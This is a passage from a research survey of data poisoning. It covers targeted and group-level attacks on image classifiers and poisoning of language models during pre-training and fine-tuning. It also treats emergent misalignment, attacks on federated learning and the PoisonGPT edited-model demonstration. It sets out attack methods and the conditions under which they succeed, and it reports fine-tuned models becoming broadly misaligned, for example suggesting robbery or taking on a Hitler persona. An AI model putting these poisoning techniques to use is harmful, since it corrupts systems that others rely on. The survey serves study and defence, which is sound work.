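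The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the 1,801 training images (including the poison), so it could always fit every image. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible when people retrain only the last layer.

The second experiment retrained every layer of a smaller network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One poison image was no longer enough, because retraining changed the earlier layers so that a poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the target aeroplane's features stayed with those of the other aeroplanes. With 50 varied poison images, or 0.1% of the standard training set, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials.

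In the CIFAR-10 test, the flat boundary in the last layer hardly turned. The network could not learn features that separated the target from 50 different poison images, so the target's features moved across the boundary with theirs. In both experiments, the decision boundary in input space moved past the target photograph. This change came from the last layer in the dog-and-fish test and from the earlier layers in the CIFAR-10 test.

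The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the 50 aeroplane images that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% for aeroplane images chosen at random.

### Errors for one group

A targeted attack requires the attacker to know the exact input in advance. Jagielski and colleagues relaxed this requirement by attacking a whole group of inputs and testing on members the attacker had never seen. Their attacker also had no access to the victim's training data, only to a separate sample of the same kind, and could add training examples but not change or remove existing ones.

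The experiments used four data sets: CIFAR-10 photographs, faces to classify by gender, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and census records (called Adult) to classify by income. In most experiments, a program divided the data into 100 groups of similar examples. The attacker then added examples that resembled one group but had a false label. The number of added examples was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the number in the group.

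With a large image network on CIFAR-10, 126 false examples, or 0.5% of the training set, raised one group's error rate by 74 percentage points. In a face dataset, 29 false examples among 7,000 clean ones raised a group's error rate by 50 points. Film reviews were harder to poison. When only the final parts of the language network were retrained, an equal number of false reviews raised the error rate of the worst-affected group by less than 5 points. Retraining the whole network raised the increase to 20 points, and doubling the number of false reviews raised it to 51.

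The members of a group lie close together in the network's internal representation. If correctly and falsely labelled examples are about equally common there, the data no longer favour the correct label, much as in the proof of Kearns and Li's theorem. A flexible network can then change its answer for the whole cluster while barely changing its decision boundary elsewhere. The group has to be reasonably separate from other data, or the network will also make errors outside the group. Large networks were generally more vulnerable than small ones, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn boundaries more specific to each group.

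Another of their experiments supports the idea that the classifications of neighbouring inputs change together. They used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack, on 30 photographs at once with 500 poison images. It changed the classification of an average of 13.4% of the photographs when all 30 came from one cluster, and 7.2% when they were a random selection from one class.

The largest figures describe the worst-affected of many groups, so someone who wants to harm a particular group may do less well. When Jagielski and colleagues defined groups in the census data by education, race and gender, the five worst-affected groups lost an average of 19.5 points of accuracy at the highest budget, compared with 36.7 for groups that the program had found. Accuracy still fell from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women who had graduated from high school.

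The damage also fell sharply, to about 16 points, when the attacker used a different network from the victim's to find the groups in CIFAR-10. The collateral damage was not always negligible, averaging 1.3 points with the large CIFAR-10 network and 2.9 points with the large face network for the five worst-affected groups. An owner with a reliable record of past accuracy might notice a fall of that size, but couldn't tell from it which group was affected.

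### Attacks under ordinary training conditions

Researchers tested each new attack with their own choice of network, training method and data, usually one that suited the attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several of these experiments in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and changed one condition at a time.

The method from Poison Frogs succeeded in 92% of trials under conditions close to its original ones. The rate fell to 51% when the victim switched to a more common training algorithm and used routine data augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training photographs). The same changes cut the success rate of a rival method, Convex Polytope, from 88% to 19%. Both methods succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim used a different kind of network from the one the attacker had prepared for. When the target photograph was a mirror image of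 the one the attacker expected, the Poison Frogs method worked 7% of the time. This matters for physical objects, because a camera rarely captures them from exactly the same angle twice.

Some of the supposedly inconspicuous poison images also turned out to be visibly distorted. For a fair comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set a common limit on how much an attacker could alter each image, selected targets at random, and fixed the budget at 1% of the training images. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for the attacks that need no trigger:

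| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs method | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the two newer methods did much better than the older ones against a network trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32%. The benchmark is good evidence that the early success rates were fragile, but it doesn't show that the threat was small, because the attacks were improving at the same time.

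It also gives reason to doubt that the percentage of poisoned training data is a good measure of an attack's difficulty. With that percentage fixed at 1%, success rates changed substantially with the size of the training set, and in no consistent direction. A result from poisoning 1% of 2,500 images is therefore weak evidence of what poisoning 1% of a million would do.

### Easy and hard targets

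Xu and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026) argue that averages over random targets are misleading even under fixed conditions. They used the Witches' Brew method to attack 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. For each photograph, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels, training eight networks per attempt with 1% poison.

The average success rate was 79%. But 59% of the attempts succeeded with all eight networks, and 17% succeeded with fewer than 40% of them. (The average is far above the benchmark's 26% partly because the attacker here knew the victim's type of network, while the benchmark averaged over three types.)

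Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets were easy or hard without running any attack. They trained many clean networks and recorded how often the networks classified each photograph correctly throughout training. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against the 50 photographs with the least consistent record and 47% of the time against the 50 with the most consistent. A photograph whose classification keeps changing during clean training probably lies near the decision boundary, so a small movement is enough to flip it. Shafahi and colleagues likewise found a higher success rate for low-confidence aeroplanes.

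The difference between consistent and inconsistent photographs was clearer with less poison. With dogs as targets and 1% poison, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. At 0.1%, it succeeded 66% of the time against inconsistent photographs and 26% against consistent ones.

The easiest targets probably look somewhat easier to poison than they are, because clean networks already gave the attacker's preferred answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and wrong class across all ten classes. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from one later comparison. How consistently networks classify a photograph predicts its resistance to this attack better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly selected aeroplanes, the correlation was only about 0.14, and on TinyImageNet the pattern broke down. The researchers attribute the TinyImageNet result to networks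 that had not learned the task well enough.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success against the hardest targets, as a stricter test of an attack. The relevance of this figure depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who needs one particular malicious file to pass has to use that file however difficult it is, while one with a thousand suitable files can pick an easy one. In the second case, the average success rate understates the danger.

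### Data that resist, and why narrow attacks still work

Resistance also varies between whole data sets. Suya and colleagues ran four leading indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers with a poisoning budget of 3%. The four attacks mostly performed alike on any one data set. For an SVM, the best attack added less than 4 percentage points of error on the digits 1 and 7 and on the digits 6 and 9. It added about 9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and more than 30 on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters. None of the attacks was effective on the Adult census data.

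Suya and colleagues tested whether the vulnerable data sets were simply harder to classify. They made the Enron task easier by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary, and the attacks still raised the error rate by more than 30 points.

Their mathematical analysis gives a better explanation. For data drawn from idealised bell-shaped distributions, they prove that a linear classifier can resist even the best possible attack if the two classes lie far apart, each class is tightly bunched, and the attacker has little freedom in placing false examples. Well-separated classes have a wide gap between them, so the boundary can move some distance without crossing any honest data, as it did in the toy filter. Limits on permissible examples, such as a valid range for pixel values, also restrict how far the attacker can move the boundary. The proof covers only the idealised case, but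 the same properties largely explained the differences among the real data sets.

Evidence about indiscriminate poisoning of deep networks is thinner, and Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that it had been studied less than targeted attacks. It is plausibly difficult because training settles only where the pull of the poisoned examples on the model's parameters balances the pull of the clean ones. Clean examples pull strongly away from a rule that is wrong about most inputs, but they hardly conflict with one that is wrong about a single photograph. In 2023, Lu, Kamath and Yu proved that an attacker needs a minimum amount of poisoned data to reach a particular set of parameters. Xu and colleagues used a general form of this theorem to estimate the minimum for changing a model's answer on one CIFAR-10 image, and the averages ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data. These figures are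 only lower bounds, and they rest on a stand-in for the parameters that a real attack would produce.

Resistance to general damage therefore gives a system limited protection, because a narrow attack doesn't need to cause any. In tests on the dog and fish photographs, Suya and colleagues used a budget of 3%, or 54 images in a training set of 1,800, to raise overall error by about 9 points. Shafahi and colleagues needed one image to change how the model classified a photograph of their choice.

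Some groups within a dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning even when the dataset as a whole resists it. Linear classifiers trained on census data resisted every indiscriminate attack that Suya and colleagues tried, but when Jagielski and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same data, 48 false records raised one group's error rate by 67 percentage points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on many groups in these data and still found that their vulnerability varied widely. Even if two classes are far apart overall, some groups within them may lie close to the decision boundary.

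## Experiments on language models

At each step in writing a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Poisoning shifts these probabilities. This may bias the model towards a product, lead it to make false claims about medicine, or change how it behaves on many unrelated subjects.

### Probabilities instead of a boundary

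If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability that the model gives this answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the parameters to make the training text more probable. The loss for one answer is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, a sum with one term for each token. If enough training examples describe the same brand as the better one, that brand's name becomes more probable after similar questions.

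Such a shift can be hard to notice. Suppose a clean model recommends printer brand A in 45% of its answers and brand B in 55%, and poisoning reverses the two figures. No single answer would look wrong, and someone would have to ask for a recommendation many times to detect the change.

The size of the reported effect depends on the measure. Some researchers check which of two answers the model considers more probable. By that test, raising the probability of the attacker's answer from 45% to 55% is a complete success, while raising it from 5% to 45% doesn't count at all. Others generate many answers and count how often the attacker's content appears, which is closer to what users would see.

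### Planting beliefs during pre-training

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text that developers collect largely from the web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, while the fourth, which they call belief manipulation, needed no trigger.

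This attack covered 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. The researchers chose at random which product the attack would favour, so that a model's existing preferences would not consistently help the attack. For the factual comparisons, they always chose the false answer. For each comparison, they put 40 questions in the poisoned data and kept another 10 for testing, so the test measured whether the bias carried over to new wording, but not to new products or facts.

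The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models further on clean data to make them helpful and harmless chatbots, and compared them with unpoisoned models. The poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answers more often, for both products and facts. In one example, the largest model wrote that Texas has a smaller area than California and gave false figures for both.

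The paper's well-known poisoning rate of 0.001% applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%, and they trained their models on only about 5% of the data in a full training run.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested smaller amounts of poison on three of the same product pairs. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% poison. They mixed the poison in directly, so it did not have to pass the filters that text planted on the web would face. The models' preferences shifted clearly towards the attacker's choice. Later training on clean conversations and safety examples weakened the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while a model with 709 million parameters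 kept less than 15%.

### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with about 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation. The training data came from The Pile, a widely used collection that includes medical sources such as PubMed. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. Accounts of the study don't make clear whether this means 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 4.8%, which would be a smaller effect.

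The figure shows that a very small share of the training data can have a measurable effect. It does not estimate how often a patient's routine question would get a harmful answer, because *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the test prompts as adversarial. The false articles are probably better compared with the other text about vaccines than with the whole dataset. That text is only a small part of any general collection, and the effect of the false articles depends mainly on how much of it there is, as with the rare input in Kearns and Li's proof.

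The poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main signal of safety. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that there is far too much training data for medical experts to screen. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Developers can run this kind of check without finding the poisoned articles or knowing that anyone planted them.

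### PoisonForge: ten examples among a thousand

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, so a handful of false examples can make up a noticeable share of the data. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for task-level poisoning during fine-tuning, in which a model might, for example, insert the attacker's chosen word only into poems.

The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set contained 1,000 benign examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from the target task. In the main experiment, the target task was writing a poem or story from a title. Each poisoned example had a year, an animal, a place or a person's name inserted either once or five times. In some versions the inserted content was always the same word, and in others it could be any member of a category, such as any Central American country. These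 choices give 16 configurations, and the researchers tested each one on every model with a target length of 500 words.

They used three measures. The attack success rate was the share of outputs on the target task that contained the content. The spillover rate was the same share on tasks the attacker did not want to affect, measured on 500 inputs from 50 tasks that were not in the training set. They measured general ability by comparing the poisoned models with the originals on three standard benchmarks.

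Eleven of the 12 models inserted the content more than 70% of the time in their worst configurations. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for a model that learned to put years into its writing. The average success rate across all models and configurations was 38.8%.

The worst-case figure applies to an attacker who doesn't mind what the model inserts, but most attackers would want something specific. Repeating the content five times per example roughly doubled the success rate, and some categories were much easier to plant than others. With five mentions per example, models inserted any year from the category in 77.9% of outputs, but any person's name from the category in only 12.7%. They inserted a fixed name more often, in 50.4% of outputs.

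The years the models produced are also evidence that they learned a general rule. The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39 different years, 82% of which were not in the poisoned examples. Searching the outputs for words from known poisoned examples would therefore miss most of these years. When the models produced names, however, they mainly repeated the two or three they had seen.

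Mean spillover was 0.47%, though Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged more than 1.3%. No configuration exceeded 6.6%. The models had never mentioned the content on the benign tasks before fine-tuning, so Sun and colleagues attribute all the spillover to the poison. On the target task, some mentions could be coincidence, because a poem may include birds even without poisoning. But coincidence probably explains little of the result, since one of the models had an average success rate of only 2.1% when the researchers trained it differently on the same kind of poisoned data.

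Benchmark scores differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point. The largest difference was an improvement of 3.4 points. Small differences are expected because the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions and include no requests for poems.

The poison budget of 1% makes the attack look harder than it was. None of the 1,000 benign examples came from the target task, so every poem in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Clean poems would have given the model competing examples, but the experiments do not show how many would be needed to protect the model.

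#### Output length and training loss

Longer texts were harder to poison. When the attacker wanted one fixed word to appear once, the average success rate was 33.7% for texts of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to dilution. The loss has a term for every token, so one inserted word contributes a smaller share of the training signal in a longer text.

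The average success rate also depended on the task. It was 38.8% for writing from a title, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story, and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. A prompt that specifies more of what the text must contain leaves less room for unrelated content.

Developers may also be able to dilute the poison simply by computing the fine-tuning loss on all tokens, including the instruction. They often compute it only on the response, so that the model learns to answer instructions and not to write them. Including the instruction means that part of the training signal comes from text that contains no poison. For example, if a response and its instruction each have 100 tokens, one token inserted in the response accounts for one loss term in 100 when the loss covers only the response, and one in 200 when it covers both.

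In tests on three models, this change reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. The rate fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The method takes little effort to try, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

The difference between two training methods was even larger. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a common method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Three models had an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, but 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters. The researchers again suggest dilution as the cause, this time across parameters. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, so each training step changed the parameters less. The models may therefore have learned less from all the fine-tuning data, poisoned or not. Similar benchmark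 scores don't rule this out, because a model that learned very little would keep its original scores.

### Narrow training with broad effects

PoisonForge measures spillover by looking for the planted content on other tasks, so it would not detect other kinds of change. Research on emergent misalignment shows that such changes can be large. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

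*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from that work. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that flawed code alone is not enough. It seems to matter whether the answer gives the user something harmful they didn't ask for.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers and tested it with 44 unrelated questions. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking data by eye, caused slightly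 more misalignment than absurd ones.

When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment appeared once the incorrect ones made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data, far above the 1% in PoisonForge. An attacker who contributes a few examples to a large data set would probably not cause such misalignment, but one who supplies a whole data set on a narrow subject might.

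The effect also appears in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that four model families, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, had lower alignment scores after fine-tuning on insecure code.

#### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a change of persona. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they associate with toxic characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, part of what a model learns from training on bad advice about cars is to write as a character who would give bad advice on any subject.

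Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. They found that the closer a test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that misalignment varies across questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict it.

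Wang and colleagues changed the behaviour by intervening on a feature, which is good evidence that the feature matters in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues instead found a correlation that predicts which prompts will be affected, which a single persona would not explain by itself. Their result also resembles what Jagielski and colleagues saw in classifiers, where the answers for neighbouring inputs tended to change together. If the correlation holds generally, developers could estimate before training which subjects a suspicious data set is most likely to affect.

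#### Weird generalization

Broad changes can also come from data that contains nothing harmful. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a paper in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

A commenter on the post offers a plausible explanation. The model's pre-training data contained many texts by 19th-century writers but probably none by people who wrote like Victorians only when the subject was birds. The model may therefore learn to write like a 19th-century author in general more easily than it learns to do so only for one arbitrary subject.

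The same paper describes a deliberate version, in which a model fine-tuned on 90 individually harmless biographical details that matched Hitler adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this, since checking examples one at a time would turn up nothing to remove.

### Accident or attack?

If a careless supplier and an attacker provide the same examples and the training is the same, the resulting model is the same, because training uses only the data and not the contributor's intentions. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hypothetical company that wants to fine-tune a model to edit news articles. The company asks for balanced data but accidentally collects articles that favour one side on some issues. A political campaign could have planted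 the same articles on purpose.

Outputs alone are therefore poor evidence of an attack. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses training data attribution, which estimates how adding or removing particular examples would change a model's behaviour. The method may help an owner find the examples responsible for the misbehaviour, but the owner would still need records of who supplied them and why.

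Attempts to repair a model can make the distinction harder to draw. Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding, it gave a substantial number on two of the eight test questions. An investigator could easily mistake this behaviour for a backdoor, although nobody had tried to plant one.

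### The dispute over model size

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, while Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship. Bowen's group fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One kind of poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, a second taught them to be hostile towards a politician, and a third planted a backdoor in code. The researchers measured how much each model's score changed after fine-tuning, so that they would not attribute existing bias to the poison.

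They then estimated how this difference changes with the logarithm of model size, adjusting for the poison budget and the model series. After five passes through the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in size would add about 0.15 to the harmful-request score and 0.09 to the political-bias score, both of which run from 0 to 1. The trend for the backdoor was also positive but not significant. But in one series, Gemma-2, larger models probably learned less from the poison.

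Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between model size and attack success across 864 combinations of model and configuration, after adjusting for the task, the output length and the other features of the attack. The correlation was not significant. But they grouped the models into three size classes, with only two models in the largest, and did not adjust for model family. If some families are more vulnerable than others at every size, those differences can hide a trend within each family.

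Their results for individual models look more like Bowen's than the overall correlation suggests. These are the average success rates in the main experiment:

| Model family | Success rate by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3 billion: 30.1%; 7 billion: 37.1%; 14 billion: 52.2%; 32 billion: 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 4 billion: 33.7%; 8 billion: 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3 billion: 41.6%; 8 billion: 43.8% |
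| Gemma-2 | 2 billion: 38.4%; 9 billion: 35.8% |

The rate mostly rises with size in the Qwen families and falls slightly in Gemma-2, the same exception that Bowen and colleagues found. This is suggestive at best. The differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small enough to be chance, since results varied by several points when the researchers repeated some experiments with different data samples. The two studies also planted different behaviors, and model size may affect learning to comply with harmful requests differently from learning to mention a year.

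Both studies concern fine-tuning, and experiments on pre-training do not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on belief manipulation in their pre-training experiments. Graf and colleagues found that the initial shift was roughly the same at every size, especially with higher budgets, but that larger models lost more of it in later training. This is nearly the opposite of what Bowen's result might suggest, although the largest model Graf and colleagues tested was smaller than the smallest in Bowen's study.

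Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers hold constant. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training data fixed and gave larger models more data, so their largest model was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, and found that 250 had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That result is for backdoors, and it may not apply to trigger-free poisoning, where accurate text on the same subject can counteract the false documents.

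*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) added gibberish or unwanted French translations to the training data of four sizes of model and measured how well each model predicted clean text. The relationship between the amount of poison and the damage changed as training progressed. Two studies that stop training at different points could therefore disagree about the effect of model size, even if they used the same models and the same poison.

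## Experiments on altered parameters

A data poisoner has to work through training, where clean examples pull the parameters back towards the correct rule. An attacker who can change the parameters directly meets no such resistance and doesn't need a poison budget, but does need access. Researchers have tested three places where an outsider might get it: the updates that participants send during shared training, the model file that a developer publishes, and the memory of the machine that runs the model. (An insider could also interfere with training itself.)

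### Averaging updates from many clients

The participants in federated learning, called clients, may be phones or hospitals, and they keep their data to themselves. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of them. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of numbers that gives the change in each parameter. In the basic method, the server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

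$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n$ for the number of clients in the round, and $\eta$ for a step size that the server chooses.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training. Suppose nine honest clients propose changes to one parameter of 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, which average 0.10. If a tenth client sends −100, the average of all ten is −9.91, and the honest clients' values barely affect it. According to *GuardFed* (2025), no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one hostile client. Weighting the average doesn't help, because a large enough value from the hostile client will outweigh the rest unless its weight is zero.

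Medians and trimmed means avoid this problem. The median of the ten proposals is 0.095. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme value at each end (here 0.14 and −100) and averages the rest, which also gives 0.095. The server calculates the median or trimmed mean separately for each parameter. Norm bounding instead shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.2, the server would turn −100 into −0.2, and the average would be 0.07.

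An attacker can still send modest values that pull the model slightly in the wrong direction each round. This is easier when the clients' data differ a lot, because honest updates then differ too and a malicious one stands out less. According to *GuardFed*, defences that look for statistical outliers perform significantly worse in this situation.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most research on federated poisoning had assumed far too many hostile clients. Earlier studies typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all active in every round, and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients.

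The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, estimated that an attacker who can only corrupt the data on devices could realistically reach at most 0.1% of clients, and that one who breaks into devices and writes their updates directly could reach at most 0.01%. They then measured accuracy under both attacks at these rates, with a server that used plain averaging. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupted data lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and tampering with updates lowered it to 82.9%. On Purchase, another standard data set, accuracy was 85.4% without an attack, 85.3% with corrupted data and 76.4% with tampered updates.

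The paper contains conflicting figures for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. In the introduction, corrupted data lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and direct tampering lowers it by 10. In the results section, corrupted data lowers accuracy by about 5 points and direct tampering by about 2.

Damage stays low mainly because the server rarely selects a hostile client. If one client in 10,000 is hostile and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. But with plain averaging, a single such round can stop the model from learning further. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that reached 82.9% and then collapsed would still score 82.9%. Their figures for averaging are therefore a good guide only if the operator notices the collapse and has saved earlier versions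 of the model.

With robust methods such as norm bounding, trimmed means or Multi-Krum (which averages only updates that lie close to one another), attacks at the realistic rates lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point on all three data sets. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with direct tampering by 0.1% of clients, ten times their realistic maximum. Trimmed means and Multi-Krum lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. Norm bounding takes about as much computation as plain averaging, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, which can be as high as 5,000. The researchers concluded that defences that need little computation are enough for large production systems.

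That conclusion covers only indiscriminate poisoning, not targeted attacks. The researchers studied indiscriminate poisoning partly because they think a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. An operator who has never seen the model reach 85% may assume that 80% is its maximum. This qualifies the view of Vassilev and colleagues that standard performance figures usually reveal such attacks, since those figures help only if the operator knows what accuracy to expect.

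Evidence is also more limited for smaller federations, such as a group of banks or hospitals. Corrupted data had no effect in these experiments, even with plain averaging. The case against direct tampering is untested and relies on the members having contracts with one another and professionals maintaining their software.

### A benchmark of federated defences

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. Every client took part in every round, whereas an attacker in a large production system would have to wait to be selected. The table gives the final models' average accuracy under eight attacks that tamper with updates. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on the MNIST digits and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across the defences.

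| How the server combines updates | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

The trimmed mean did slightly worse than plain averaging on MNIST, although it gives much better protection against a single extreme value. Some of the eight attacks use updates that look ordinary, and trimming has little effect on those. FLTrust, the defence that did best, compares each client's update with one that the server computes from a small set of trusted data. Hostile clients can't influence the server's update, but somebody has to collect the trusted data and keep it clean.

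Both defences did worse when the clients' data differed. Under one of the two training algorithms, the median reached 91.9% on MNIST when all clients had similar data, but only 52.3% when some had many more examples of certain digits than others. FLTrust fell much less, from 95.4% to 88.3%. A defence that works when clients have similar data may therefore work less well in a real federation, where one hospital's patients differ from another's.

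The benchmark included one targeted attack without a trigger, in which hostile clients relabelled one class of their examples as another. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded on 26.6% of the targeted inputs for MNIST and 9.1% for CIFAR-10. The standard backdoor attack succeeded on 73% to 74%. This suggests that changing answers on clean inputs is harder in federated learning than planting a backdoor, probably because honest clients' data counteract false labels but not a trigger.

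### PoisonGPT and edited model files

Most users of open models take no part in training and download a finished file. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how someone could plant a false fact in such a file. They used a published technique for editing single facts to alter GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. It answered another question in the demonstration correctly.

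They uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page told visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The experiment therefore showed that such a file could be published, but not how many people would have used it unknowingly.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin took this as a sign that benchmarks would miss such an edit. ToxiGen did fail to detect the changed fact about the moon landing, but the result is weaker evidence that the edit left everything else intact. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space history, and a broader set of factual questions might have revealed side effects. Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security,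 was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security disclosed what it had done. The site already blocked outsiders from uploading under EleutherAI's real name, so the deception depended on a user overlooking the misspelling. According to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*, a Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models needed closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats.

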